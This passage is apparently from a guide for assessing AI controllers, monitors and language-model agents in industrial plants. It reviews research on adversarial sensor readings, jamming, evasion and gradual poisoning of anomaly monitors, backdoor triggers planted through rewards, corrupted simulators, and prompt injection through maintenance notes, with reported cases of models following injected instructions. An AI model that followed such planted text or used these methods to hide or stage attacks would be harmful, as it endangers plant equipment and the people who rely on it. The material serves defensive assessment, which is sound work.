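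Attacks in this test had only about a quarter of the effect when the controller chose from a fixed set of charging rates instead of a continuous range, in line with the pump-rounding example. When the changes were small enough, the altered readings as a group were statistically indistinguishable from normal ones, but the jumps from one reading to the next could still be told apart from normal jumps. A check on how fast each reading changes could therefore catch some attacks that a check on its range would miss.

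Conventional controls are vulnerable too. *Sensor Attacks and Resilient Defense on HVAC Systems* (2023) describes false sensor readings that account for a building's physical behaviour and get past its fault-detection rules. They make the heating and cooling system miss the power level committed to the grid. In a detailed model of one building, a controller designed for the worst case cut that error by over 60%. A test of an AI controller should therefore feed the same false readings to the controls it would replace, to show whether the AI makes the harm worse.

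### Choosing the moment

Unlike an image classifier's mistake, which doesn't affect the next image, a controller's mistake changes the state of the plant from which it makes its next decision. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this compounding as a recurring theme in research on attacks against reinforcement learning. Compounding lets an attacker choose when to act as well as what to alter.

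At the invented pumping station, one false decision that stops every pump during the day lowers the tank level by 3.75 percentage points before the next decision, 15 minutes later. If the tank is 90% full, the scheduler can turn on all three pumps and regain the loss in the next 15 minutes. The attacker would need eight false decisions in a row to bring the tank from 60% to the alarm at 30%, but only two if it started at 34%. An attacker who can watch the level could wait for a hot day with a low tank, so a test that spreads its false readings evenly over the year would understate the risk.

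Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, compared attackers with and without this choice on a simulated 14-bus grid, where an AI switches connections to keep lines from overloading. They envision the AI advising a human dispatcher, but the simulation carried out its recommendations directly. Each of the 35 episodes could last up to four weeks of simulated time, or 8,064 five-minute steps.

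One program produced random faults, as a failing data system might. A second used gradients to alter the readings by up to 10% at every step. A third used reinforcement learning to find the most damaging alterations and the best times to make them. Tjhay and colleagues measured how long the grid survived, the total reward and the reward per action, each as a percentage of its value without an attack.

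| Source of false readings | Survival and total reward | Reward per action | AI decisions changed per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults | Mostly above 90% | Much reduced | 6 to 34 |
| Gradient-based attacker | Above 90% | Above 120% | 1.7 |
| Learned attacker | Below 30% | Below 30% | 53 |

The gradient-based attacker rarely changed the AI's decisions, and when it did, the new decision was fairly similar to the original. Testing with that attacker alone would have made the AI look robust.

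Timing wasn't the learned attacker's only advantage, however. It could also exceed the 10% bound by replacing up to three readings with zero or a very large number, either of which a plausibility check might catch. Tjhay and colleagues didn't separate the effect of these extreme values from that of timing. Their random faults also included zeros, about one time in five, and usually did little damage. This suggests that zeros at random moments don't explain the collapse, though the very large values might. Running the learned attacker again with a strict 10% limit would show the effect of timing alone.

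The 10% figure is also open to question. It comes from earlier research that found state estimation fails to detect changes up to that size. But Zografopoulos and colleagues show that when gradient methods borrowed from image recognition are used on grids, the altered readings no longer fit the network's equations, which raises the residual. Their example is an attack on an AI monitor, but the same error check can also screen a controller's inputs. To evade it, an attacker would have to combine the two techniques by choosing, from the errors that leave the residual unchanged, the one that most misleads the AI.

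Tjhay and colleagues call their attacks black-box because the attacker doesn't know the AI's parameters. The gradient-based attack still requires access to the AI's score for its preferred action, which a control system may not display. The attacker nudges each reading up and down and observes how that score changes, which takes two queries per reading, repeated many times. In practice, an attacker would probably need a copy of the model.

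How long a deviation lasts can matter as much as how large it is. In one episode with the learned attacker, the AI returned the grid to its undisturbed state about 20 steps (under two hours) after a large deviation. After a smaller deviation, recovery took about 200 steps (most of a day).

### Attacks on the equipment side

Some well-known results on AI and power grids come from attacks that damage the grid rather than alter its readings. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained attackers to disconnect power lines in grids run by AI controllers that had done well in a grid-operation competition. The controllers still received true readings of the damaged grid.

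On a simulated grid with 59 lines, one winning controller lasted an average of 738 out of a possible 864 steps without an attack. It lasted 65 steps when a program disconnected lines at random, and 46 when a learned attacker chose them. Much of the damage therefore came from losing lines at all, and less from how they were chosen. After adversarial training against the learned attacker, the controller lasted 333 steps under attack and the full 864 without one. After training against random disconnections instead, it lasted only 24 steps against the learned attacker.

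Pan and colleagues also found that an attacker trained against one controller could defeat another. An attacker trained against the competition winner cut a rival controller's survival from 451 steps to 98. Keeping the rival's model secret would have given it little protection, because much the same power lines mattered for both controllers.

These results are useful for measuring how well an AI handles sudden outages. They are weaker evidence about deception, because someone who can disconnect power lines does not need to mislead an AI.

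In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) used simulated navigation tasks to test attacks that alter a controller's commands. They point out that a well-trained controller still sees where the vehicle really is, so its next command tends to correct the deviation. False readings can prevent this correction by hiding the deviation from the controller.

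### Attacks built from recorded operation

In the white-box tests, the attacker has a copy of the model, but records of normal operation may be enough. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked controllers designed to respect safety limits, such as a maximum speed. The attacker had 20 recorded safe runs and a simulator for the same task, but had no access to the controller's parameters and could not try inputs on it.

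From these, the attacker's program learned to recognise the states that safe runs avoid, and built a stand-in for the controller and a model of how the vehicle moves. It used all three to predict which small change in the readings would lead towards an unsafe state, then applied that change to the real controller's inputs. Across five simulated tasks, each tested at three attack strengths, the attack caused more violations than random errors did in 12 of the 15 cases.

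The researchers then tried the attack on a small wheeled robot that drives around an indoor track. They altered the numbers the robot's software had extracted from its camera and motion sensors, but left the camera image itself alone. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked runs, but stayed on it in all 5 runs with random errors of the same size and all 20 runs without an attack. The sample and the robot are small, but this is physical evidence, and the attack had more effect than random errors, as expected from the 40-input sum.

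In simulation, recorded runs from a different controller for the same task usually worked about as well as runs from the controller under attack. If this carries over to industry, records from a sister plant could help an attacker. Most of the simulated attacks used 6,000 recorded steps, which is about four days of plant history at one reading a minute. Four days of steady plant operation might reveal much less than 20 complete runs of a robot, though, because the plant may never come near its limits.

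Broda-Milian and colleagues had earlier attacked their battery controller in a similar way, using a stand-in model trained on the controller's past observations and actions. The attack significantly increased electricity use, but it had to distort the readings more than a white-box attack did to achieve a similar effect. A check on the readings is therefore more likely to catch an attacker who has only these records than one with white-box access.

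The good results from adversarial training did not hold on one simulated drone task in the robot study, where three forms of it increased violations under attack from 66 per run to between 108 and 259. The controllers had been trained on other attacks but not this one. Training the controller to respond similarly to similar readings worked better. The best version of this method eliminated violations at that attack strength but halved the drone's performance in normal use.

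Fan and colleagues found that reward was a poor measure of an attack's harm, as in the voltage test. As they strengthened the attack on the drone, its reward rose from 829 to 964, while violations rose from 9 to 256 in a run of 300 steps. The drone was going faster, which earned reward but broke the limit. Plant operators who judge an AI by energy savings or throughput could miss an attack that improves those measures while using up the safety margin.

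### Blocking updates

An attacker with good enough timing may not need to falsify anything. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) studied jamming, in which an attacker blocks new commands and the actuator keeps applying the last one it received. They simulated a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and a small drone, each with one conventional controller and three that used reinforcement learning.

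An attacker trained to choose when to jam crashed every controller on every machine in all trials. Against the conventional drone controller, it needed an average of 0.76 seconds of jamming. A simpler attacker, which jammed whenever conditions looked likely to worsen in the next moment, needed 2.07 seconds and succeeded in only 58% of trials. Jamming at regular intervals crashed the conventional pendulum controller in only 3% of trials. Conventional controllers also failed, so the weakness was in machines that depend on frequent corrections, with or without AI.

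Haroon and colleagues also derived a minimum number of blocked updates, $N$, for a crash:

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(V_{\text{crit}}/V_0)}{2\ln G}$$

Here $V$ measures how far the machine is from balance, $V_0$ is its starting value, and $V_{\text{crit}}$ is the value at which control is lost. $G$ is the largest factor by which that distance can grow during one missed update. For the pendulum, $G$ is 1.22 and the formula gives a minimum of 9 missed updates, or 0.45 seconds. In simulation, an unbroken block of jamming had to last 30 updates to cause a crash in at least 95% of trials. The formula describes a simplified version of the machine, but an engineer can use it before running any test.

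Missing updates pose the greatest risk to equipment that becomes unstable within seconds. Most process equipment can go longer without them. The tank at the invented station, for example, takes hours to empty. Missing updates are also easier to notice than false ones, provided someone has set the controller to raise an alarm when updates stop.

### What simulation leaves out

Apart from the robot runs, all these results come from simulation. Zografopoulos and colleagues warn that attack detectors tested only in idealised grid models often fail under real protection logic, measurement noise and communication delays. Tests of attacks on controllers have the same limitation. Even a perfectly computed false reading may arrive too late, or noise may partly cancel it.

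The simulated attackers also had unusually good access. Most could alter every relevant reading at every step, without having to break in or stay hidden. Those that learned by trial and error practised in the same simulator where they were later tested. A real attacker would have to practise on an approximation of the plant, and the attack could then be somewhat less effective on the plant itself, as the robot attack was when it had to use a stand-in for the controller.

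The simulations also mostly leave out people and protective equipment. They stop at the AI's action or its immediate effect on a model. At the ENEOS column, a wrong valve position would do damage only if limits, alarms, interlocks and operators all failed to stop it.

Some of the effects the simulator omits could make the real result worse. False readings may mislead operators as well as the AI, so nobody steps in. Zografopoulos and colleagues note that falsified voltage data can also set off protective equipment unnecessarily, which could turn a poor control decision into an outage that the simulator cannot represent.

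These studies cover power grids, building energy systems, vehicles and balancing machines, but no distillation columns or other chemical processes. Columns respond slowly, which gives operators time to act, but their temperatures, pressures and levels are linked, so several slightly wrong readings could make one another look plausible. An assessor can't apply the grid percentages to such a unit, and has to measure sensitivity on the site's own model, using the readings that one attacker could realistically alter together.

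## Checking whether AI monitors and training data can be corrupted

False readings that mislead a controller often also reach the AI monitor that the plant may be relying on to detect them. Deceiving the monitor does no damage by itself, but it can hide another attack on the equipment or cause a needless shutdown.

An attacker can alter the data a monitor reads during operation, which is called evasion, or corrupt the data it learns from, which is called poisoning. Poisoning also works against controllers, and it can be harder to detect than evasion because every live reading may be accurate.

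### How a monitor decides to raise an alarm

Most AI monitors of plant data learn from normal operation, because plants have few recorded attacks to learn from. Some predict each reading from the other readings. Others, called autoencoders, pass the whole set of readings through a neural network that tries to reproduce it. Both kinds then compare the expected values with the ones that arrive. A common measure of the difference is

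$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

where $x_i$ is a reading, $\hat{x}_i$ the value the model expected and $n$ the number of readings. The monitor raises an alarm when $\varepsilon$ exceeds a threshold. A network that has seen only normal operation reproduces normal readings well and unfamiliar combinations badly, so the error rises when something changes.

An attacker who knows the threshold also knows how much can be hidden. Suppose the monitor at the pumping station predicts each tank level from the last reported level and the measured flows, and raises an alarm if the new reading differs by more than 1 percentage point. An intruder stops every pump during the day, so the level falls by 3.75 points every 15 minutes. The intruder also alters the reading to show a fall of only 2.75 points each time, so the monitor raises no alarm. Starting from 60%, the reported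 level passes the 30% alarm after 2 hours 45 minutes, when the tank is really at about 19%. If nobody has noticed the stopped pumps, the staff then have 75 minutes to start one by hand before the tank empties, instead of the two hours they would have had with a true reading.

A threshold of half a point would give them 90 minutes but produce more false alarms. Adding up the differences over several hours would expose the steady bias sooner, but a slightly miscalibrated flow meter could then set off the monitor too.

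### Concealment in water networks

Evasion is harder in a plant than in image recognition, where an attacker can change one pixel without regard to the rest. In a plant, as with the grid meters, altered readings have to agree with neighboring readings. *ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) adds that the attacker may be unable to see the sensors outside their control and has to compute each false value before the next reading is due.

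An older experiment shows how much these constraints limit the attacker. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) tested an autoencoder monitor on data from two water-distribution systems. One was a simulated network with 43 readings every 15 minutes, and the other was a physical testbed in Singapore with 82 readings every second. In each, someone had already disturbed the process, and the attacker had to alter the readings so that the monitor missed the disturbance. The table gives the monitor's recall, the share of attack time that it flagged.

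| What the attacker did | Simulated network | Singapore testbed |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed the process without hiding it | 60% | 68% |
| Replayed old normal readings for every sensor | 0% | 7% |
| Computed false readings for every sensor, white-box | 14% | 7% |
| Computed false readings for every sensor, black-box | 14% | 31% |
| Altered one PLC's sensors, white-box | 34% | 12% |
| Altered one PLC's sensors, black-box | 34% | 36% |
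| Saw and altered only one PLC's sensors, black-box | 39% | 45% |

Replaying a recording of a normal day hid attacks almost perfectly when the attacker controlled every sensor. With control of only some sensors in the simulated network, replay usually made detection more likely, because the replayed readings contradicted the true ones from other sensors. The computed attacks avoided this problem. The black-box attacker recorded normal traffic, trained a second autoencoder on it, and used that autoencoder to make abnormal readings look normal, without needing to query the monitor. On the testbed, 16 hours of recordings were enough to cut the monitor's recall to 24%.

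Erba and colleagues also tried the attack live on the testbed. They disturbed the process in five ways, for between 1 and 22 minutes, and the monitor detected four of the disturbances. When they used false readings to conceal the disturbances, it detected none. The black-box attack computed each set of false readings in about 5 milliseconds, well within the 10 seconds between the monitor's readings. In these live runs, the attacker could alter every reading the monitor received. The results for attacks limited to a single PLC come only from recorded or simulated data.

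Even without concealment (the first row of the table), the monitor missed about a third of the attack time on the testbed and 40% on the simulated network. A buyer who sees only the overall accuracy could overlook this. Accuracy was 97% on the testbed and 93% on the simulated network because most of the data were normal.

Li and colleagues point out that the false readings in this experiment may still violate physical laws. The attacker's network learned which readings usually occur together, but it had no equation for the flow through a pipe. A simple rule that inflow must equal outflow plus the change in storage might therefore catch readings that the neural monitor accepts. Li and colleagues designed their own attacks to satisfy linear rules like this one, and reported that the attacks still significantly reduced the performance of AI monitors for a power grid and a water treatment system.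 Such rules help most when they include a reading that the attacker can't alter.

### A reactor with false pressure readings

In the water experiments, the attacker deceived only the monitor. If the false readings also reach the controller, they can both disturb the process and hide the disturbance. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, 2018) studied this case on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that has long been a benchmark in control engineering. Conventional controllers ran the plant. The monitor predicted five safety-critical readings, including reactor pressure and temperature, from 36 other sensors and nine control signals.

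To show the danger, the researchers falsified a sensor reading and let the controllers respond. After two hours the reactor pressure passed 3,000 kPa, which is above the safety limit and could cause an explosion. They do not say whether this attack would have evaded the monitor. They then computed the largest error that an attacker who knew everything about the system could add to each critical reading without setting off an alarm.

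The neural networks predicted normal readings more accurately than linear formulas did, but they usually let the attacker hide a larger error, often much larger. Accuracy on normal data is therefore a poor guide for choosing a monitor. Averaging a neural network with a linear formula didn't solve the problem.

Adjusting the thresholds worked better. Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the threshold for the reading where a hidden error could do the most harm and raised it where an error mattered least. Repeating this step substantially reduced the largest hidden error in the linear monitor without raising the total number of false alarms. But their starting thresholds allowed about one false alarm an hour, which few control rooms would tolerate. A plant that wants fewer false alarms has to set higher thresholds, which let an attacker hide larger errors.

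### Tests from 2026

More recent neural networks have not removed the weakness. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) built a test rig that uses industrial controllers to pump liquids from two storage tanks into a mixing tank. Five types of neural network monitored the rig for attacks. The attacker only delayed messages between controller and equipment, without falsifying any, so that valves acted slightly late. Two reinforcement-learning programs ran the attack. One chose when and for how long to interfere, and the other chose which messages to delay. The researchers trained both in a simulation before trying them on the rig.

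| Attack | Recall of the five monitors |
|---|---|
| Random delays | 84–99% |
| Learned delays, black-box | 69–70% |
| Learned delays, grey-box | 28–37% |
| Learned delays, white-box | 0.1% or less |

In their summary, Pasikhani and colleagues report that recall fell by 17 to 28% in the black-box case and by up to 99.95% in the white-box case, relative to each monitor's score against random delays. For one monitor, however, their figures imply a black-box fall of nearly 30%.

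A recall of 70% means little on its own, because only about half of the monitors' alarms in the black-box test were correct. If the test data contained equal numbers of attacked and normal periods, a monitor would have flagged about 70% of the attacked periods and 68% of the normal ones, which is barely better than guessing.

The physical effects were modest. The quiet version of the attack caused an error of about 3% in holding setpoints, and a more aggressive version about 9%. In a tuning run, the quiet version reduced throughput by about 4% and increased actuator cycles by about 8%, which could spoil batches and wear valves over months. The researchers expect such delays to be easier to notice in fast motion control and safety loops, where a few milliseconds matter. The attacker also needs a position between the controller and its equipment. Cruder sabotage may be possible from there,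 but delaying messages might go unnoticed for longer.

All five monitors were neural networks. Pasikhani and colleagues left out detectors based on physical rules, such as a check that a tank level rises when its inlet valve is open. They also left out side-channel detectors, which measure something outside the data stream, such as the magnetic field around a controller. The results therefore can't show whether a plant with those checks would have missed the attack. The best combination of defences raised the monitors' average recall from 33% to 52%, so they still missed almost half of the attacks.

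In June 2026, Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues published *FEVA-ICS*, a benchmark that covers a wider range of monitors. They tested 14, from decision trees to neural networks, on public data from two water systems. Their attacker knew nothing about a monitor's design but could see whether it raised an alarm. The attack shifted related readings together, in the directions they normally move, and kept the shift that produced the most wrong answers. The shifts were meant both to hide attacks and to trigger false alarms.

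By this test, 10 of the 14 monitors ended with a recall of about zero. Five of them got every answer wrong, treating all attacks as normal and all normal operation as an attack. Ghosh and colleagues say two monitors kept some robustness. One flagged everything, so its perfect recall was worthless. The other smoothed its data before analysing them and still caught 98% of attack data. But nearly three-quarters of its alarms were false, which also makes it a failure for a plant that stops equipment on an alarm.

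The benchmark's most important assumption is that the attacker can try one shift after another and observe the response. Erba and colleagues ruled this out for a real plant, because each failed attempt might raise the alarm. An attacker could get around that by practising on a stolen copy of the monitor or on a different monitor. Ghosh and colleagues tested four pairs of monitors. In three pairs, false readings that fooled one monitor also fooled the other in 74 to 96% of cases. The rate was only 12% for the fourth pair, in which one monitor examined several readings in sequence and the other examined single moments.

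### How retraining can shift a monitor

Conditions in a plant change as filters clog, equipment wears and the seasons change, so a monitor trained last year may raise alarms about conditions that are now normal. Some operators or suppliers therefore retrain it on recent data. To keep attacks out of the training data, they may exclude any reading that raised an alarm, but readings just below the alarm threshold are still included.

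Take a monitor that expects a bearing to run at temperature $\mu$ and raises an alarm if a reading is more than $T$ above that. At each retraining, it gives the new readings a weight $w$ and its old expectation a weight $1-w$. If an attacker reports the highest temperature that raises no alarm, the new expectation is

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = (1-w)\,\mu + w\,(\mu + T) = \mu + wT$$

so it rises by $wT$ each time. With an expected temperature of 60°C, an allowance of 5°C, and weekly retraining with a weight of 0.2, the expectation rises by 1°C a week. After 20 weeks it is 80°C, and the monitor would accept a bearing that really reached 85°C. No reading along the way raised an alarm.

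In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) tested gradual poisoning against autoencoder-based monitors. Their attacker knew the monitor's design and could falsify one sensor. The false values had to avoid triggering alarms, and they couldn't distort the monitor so much that it began rejecting normal readings. The attacker started from a normal pattern and moved step by step towards the readings of the planned attack. In recorded data from a water treatment testbed, one or a few poisoned samples were often enough, though some attacks needed dozens and others failed.

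The researchers then moved to the Tennessee Eastman simulation, where the plant reacts to each false reading. In one of their four attacks, the sensor on the flow out of a separator reads too high for almost three hours. The controller closes the valve to compensate, and liquid builds up. When the false reading ends, the valve opens again and sends a surge into the next vessel. The level there passes its safety limit, which shuts down the plant. The table shows how many alerts the monitor gave in each attack, with and without poisoning beforehand.

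| Attack on the simulated plant | Poisoned samples | Alerts without poisoning | Alerts after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed flow reads high | 11 | 276 | 0 |
| Separator outflow reads high | 5 | 349 | 71 |
| Separator outflow reads low | 4 | 73 | 0 |
| Separator outflow stuck at one value | 4 | 133 | 0 |

The 71 remaining alerts came just before the shutdown, too late to be useful. The safety limits still worked in all four cases, so the result was an outage rather than an explosion.

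These attacks took a lot of preparation. Kravchik and colleagues had to train one model to predict how the plant would respond to the poison and another to predict when it would shut down, because poisoning at the wrong moment could stop the plant too early. They trained both on many simulated attacks, and an outsider couldn't run that many on a real plant without being noticed.

Knowledge of the monitor mattered more for poisoning than for evasion. Poisoned training data designed for an autoencoder failed in all 70 trials against a different type of neural network, although it shifted that network's predictions in the intended direction. The evasion attack in the water experiments worked on two other network types. It imitated normal operation, which any good monitor of the same plant has to learn.

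Some defences had few drawbacks. Halving the alarm threshold made several of the testbed attacks fail, and the researchers could lower it further without adding false alarms. Having the monitor examine longer stretches of data also helped, and reduced its overall detection score by only 2 to 4%. Two monitors together, one examining short stretches and one long, were stronger than either alone. In a test on artificial signals, the attacker needed 8 poisoned samples against the short-stretch monitor, 5 against the long-stretch monitor and 62 against the pair. These results predate the current generation of monitors, so a supplier should repeat the tests on its own product.

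### Hidden triggers in a controller

Poisoning can also give a controller a hidden trigger, called a backdoor in NIST's taxonomy. The model works normally until a certain pattern appears in its inputs, then takes an action the attacker chose.

In reinforcement learning, an attacker would plant a backdoor through the simulator or the reward. For example, someone at the supplier could add a particular pattern of electricity prices to a small share of the pump scheduler's training runs and give the program a high reward in those runs for keeping every pump off. In all other runs, the program would receive the proper reward for a full tank and a low bill. The finished scheduler would normally save money and keep the tank full, but anyone who could later put the pattern into the price forecast could stop the pumps without access to the station.

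Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a trigger. Suppose the pattern is three prices, each within a band covering 1% of its range. If the prices varied evenly and independently, one decision in a million would match by chance. The scheduler makes about 35,000 decisions a year, so a year of testing would have about a 3.5% chance of encountering the pattern. Real prices tend to move together, but an attacker could choose a combination that almost never occurs.

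This example is only a calculation, and Kravchik and colleagues tested only gradual poisoning. A trigger gives the attacker no more control authority than the model already has, so the station's float switch and low-level alarm would still work. An assessor is more likely to find a trigger by reviewing the reward rules and training runs than by extending the trial.

### Corrupted simulators and shared models

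One wrong number in a simulator can mislead a controller, even without a trigger. Suppose someone changes the simulated volume of the station's tank from 2,000 to 2,500 m³. With the pumps off during the day, the simulated level then falls by 12 percentage points an hour, while the real one falls by 15. The scheduler learns that the level takes two and a half hours to fall from 60% to the alarm, when it really takes two. Every test in the same simulator will use the same wrong volume, so the scheduler will appear safe.

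The fast16 malware is a precedent for this kind of sabotage. It involved no AI, but it corrupted the calculations of engineering software. An AI controller trained on a corrupted simulation would carry the error into its settings without an engineer examining each result. Rerunning the calculation on another computer reveals the error only if that computer has a clean copy of the software.

Comparing the simulator with the plant's own records is a stronger check. At the station, the logs would show the level falling by 15 points an hour on days when the simulator predicts 12. The check fails if the attacker has altered the records too, or if engineers built the simulator from records that were already false. A few new measurements, such as timing the fall in level with a separate gauge, would then show whether the simulator is accurate.

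If a supplier installs one model at many sites, poisoning it once would affect every customer who received it, and local testing might miss the fault at all of them. Every site would also have the same network design, which removes an obstacle that defeated the attacker in the poisoning trials. If two plants find that their monitors agree, they have learned little, since both monitors may have the same fault. Comparing against a second supplier's monitor is more informative if that supplier trained it on different data.

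Sites usually adjust a shared model to their own equipment, which may weaken a hidden fault but won't reliably remove it. An assessor should ask the supplier which other sites use the model, and whether the supplier would tell all of them if one found a problem.

### Signs an assessor can look for

The most visible sign of gradual poisoning is a threshold or expected value that keeps moving in one direction. In the bearing example, a chart of the expected temperature would show a rise of 1°C a week for 20 weeks, even though no single week looked unusual. Wear or a warmer season can produce a similar line, so someone has to explain the change with evidence from outside the monitor, such as a handheld thermometer reading. Comparing each new version with the one staff approved at commissioning also helps, because comparing it only with last week's version would miss slow drift.

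The site can also keep a fixed set of recorded faults and run them through the monitor after every retraining. In the simulated chemical plant, this test would have shown the alerts for one attack falling from 276 to zero. The set can't cover every attack, but a monitor that misses faults it used to detect needs investigation before it goes back into service.

Undocumented retraining is another warning sign and is often easy to find. The assessor compares the date and digital fingerprint of the installed model with the site's change records. If they don't match, either someone changed the model without approval or the product retrained itself without the site's knowledge. Suppliers should state what starts a retraining, which data it uses and how to restore the previous version. Keeping the retraining schedule secret offers little protection, since Kravchik and colleagues note that an attacker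 can repeat the false readings until the model retrains on them.

For training data, the assessor needs a record of which instruments produced the readings, who exported them, and what anyone removed or corrected. Many older data sets have no such record, so the assessor can't rule out that someone has poisoned them. In that case, the supplier can train a second model on newer data of known origin and compare the two models on the same recorded events. If only the model trained on the undocumented data accepts a dangerous reading, the site should keep that model out of service until someone has found out why.

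## Assessing language-model assistants and agents connected to equipment

The controllers and monitors described so far take in numbers, so an attacker has to alter those numbers. A language model also reads text, which makes it open to prompt injection, where an attacker places text in material the model will read and the model treats it as an instruction. The attacker needs neither sensor access nor a mathematical model of the plant but, unlike someone attacking a grid estimator, can't calculate the result in advance.

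### What language models do in plants now

Most language models in industry still produce only text, so their mistakes affect a plant only if someone acts on them. In June 2026, Dragos, an American industrial security company, launched an assistant that answers questions about equipment, vulnerabilities and network activity. Analysts still make the final decisions, according to SC Media's *Dragos launches AI assistant for industrial control system cybersecurity* (2026). Other models summarise alarms, draft programs for PLCs or turn specifications into compliance records.

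An agent is a language model that can act on its own. It reads the situation, calls a software function known as a tool, reads the result and repeats these steps until it reaches a goal. Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The agents in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) use MCP to call the functions of factory machines. *IndustriConnect* (2026) provides ready-made MCP adapters for industrial equipment and tested three of them in 870 runs on mock devices. The adapters reliably handled normal operation, faults, heavy traffic and restarts, which means they would also reliably carry out a harmful command.

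Some trials have let a language model change machine settings. In *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025), an operator uses ordinary language to change settings on a spray-coating machine. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman point out in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026) that this design has no safety check between the model and the controller, although its developers note that they could add one.

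Research on power grids shows a similar gap. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) compared five language-model systems for grid work, four of which could carry out actions. Three of those four had no reported fixed check on an action's physical effect before its release. The fourth tested actions in a sandbox that relied on a language model.

### How a maintenance note becomes a command

Before a language model answers a question, the software around it combines the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents or readings that seem relevant into one long text. The model processes all of it in the same way. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) summarises a report by the Center for Internet Security that calls this the primary weakness behind prompt injection. Training can teach a model to ignore instructions in documents,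 but the report concludes that training alone is not enough protection.

Suppose the invented pumping station has an assistant that can search maintenance records and also start and stop pumps. A contractor saves a note about pump 2 that includes a sentence worded as an instruction to the assistant. The note has no effect until weeks later, when pump 2 raises an alarm and an operator asks the assistant for the likely cause. The software finds the note because it concerns pump 2, and gives it to the model along with the question. If the model follows the planted sentence, it could use its own valid login to stop the other pumps.

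If the model had no tool for stopping pumps, the same note could lead only to bad advice. An assessor therefore needs to know which text reaches the model and what actions the model can take.

| Text | Who can write it | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance note | Staff and contractors | When someone asks about that equipment |
| Alarm description | Control engineers and system integrators | When it summarises alarms |
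| Manual or safety bulletin | The supplier, or someone posing as one | When it looks up a procedure |
| Tag name (the label of a data point) | Whoever configures the controller | With almost every reading |
| Log entry | Sometimes an outsider whose connection attempt the system records | When it reviews security events |

A language model connected to a plant's equipment can act on the wording of an alarm description or tag name, so the plant has a reason to restrict who edits them. It may have had little reason before, because ordinary control software doesn't act on that wording.

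Injected text can also outlast the session it first appears in. The Center for Internet Security warns that it can remain in an agent's database and reach other applications. Similarly, a model may copy a planted claim from a supplier's specification into a compliance record that engineers later rely on. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) examines this risk and reports that no earlier literature directly addressed it.

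### What tests of injection have found

In July 2025, the pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet connected SCADA software to an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4 and asked it to summarise an email that contained hidden instructions. The assistant gave a normal summary but also tried to write a value to the SCADA system (veganmosfet, 2025, *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*). *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections* (veganmosfet, 2025) reports a later experiment on several models with a SCADA application attached, in which all of them failed. These were informal demonstrations on models that developers have since replaced.

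*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied longer attacks on a simulated nuclear control room. Five copies of one language model played the operating crew, including a senior operator and a safety adviser. The attacker could only send messages, up to ten per session, posing as someone such as a manager or equipment supplier. An attack succeeded if the plant lost any of six critical safety functions.

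The researchers replayed the same 149 attack sessions against four models, most of them small versions built for speed and low cost. Between 8.7% and 12.1% of the sessions succeeded, depending on the model. No session succeeded against all four models, but 50 succeeded against at least one. In a separate test, the attacker wrote new messages for each model and succeeded in 24% of sessions against GPT-5.4 mini and 38% against Claude Haiku 4.5. The two tests used different sets of sessions, but the higher rates suggest that replaying old attacks can understate what a persistent attacker could do.

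Adding the safety adviser helped protect one model but apparently made another more vulnerable. With ten guardrails already active and the plant running steadily, the adviser cut the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini from 20.8% to 1.4%, but raised it from 33.3% to 43.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The adviser ran on the same model as the rest of the crew, and Haiku's adviser approved many requests from attackers posing as someone in authority. A second copy of a model is therefore a weak check on the first. The plant was an abstract text simulation and each setup ran with only one random seed, so the difference between the models' results matters more than the exact percentages.

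Newer models did better against a simpler attack. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models decide whether solar installations on a simulated grid could export more power. The attacker had falsified the solar data so that unsafe requests looked safe. The models could also read smart meters that the attacker couldn't alter, and they usually did. None approved an unsafe request in full.

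Xia then added a note saying that verification was not required. Out of 29 unsafe requests each, Haiku approved two, Sonnet approved one and Opus approved none. Opus's true failure rate could still be almost 10%, because 29 requests is a small sample. The attacker also didn't adapt the note to the agents' behaviour. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), which tested security assistants with planted log entries, also found that the models now used in commercial products substantially mitigate direct injection. This is progress, but an occasional failure could still be serious if the model can operate equipment.

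Public advisories about prompt injection in named industrial assistants are hard to find, but the lack of an advisory isn't evidence that a product is safe. One reason for the lack may be that there is often no single bug to fix. In the email test, veganmosfet found no fault in the software connecting the assistant to SCADA, and blamed the way agents handle untrusted text. Flaws in office products are better documented. In GeminiJack, for example, instructions planted in shared documents or calendar entries caused a Google enterprise search product to send data to an outside server.

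Test results for one setup may not apply to another, because they depend on the model, its instructions and its tools. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, a testbed that lets users change one of these components at a time. Stormbreaker can also make a scenario progressively harder until the model fails.

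### Why a text filter can't tell whether a command is safe

A common defence is a filter that screens text for attacks or harmful requests. It may recognise a request to bypass a safety guard, but it can miss a dangerous command written in ordinary words.

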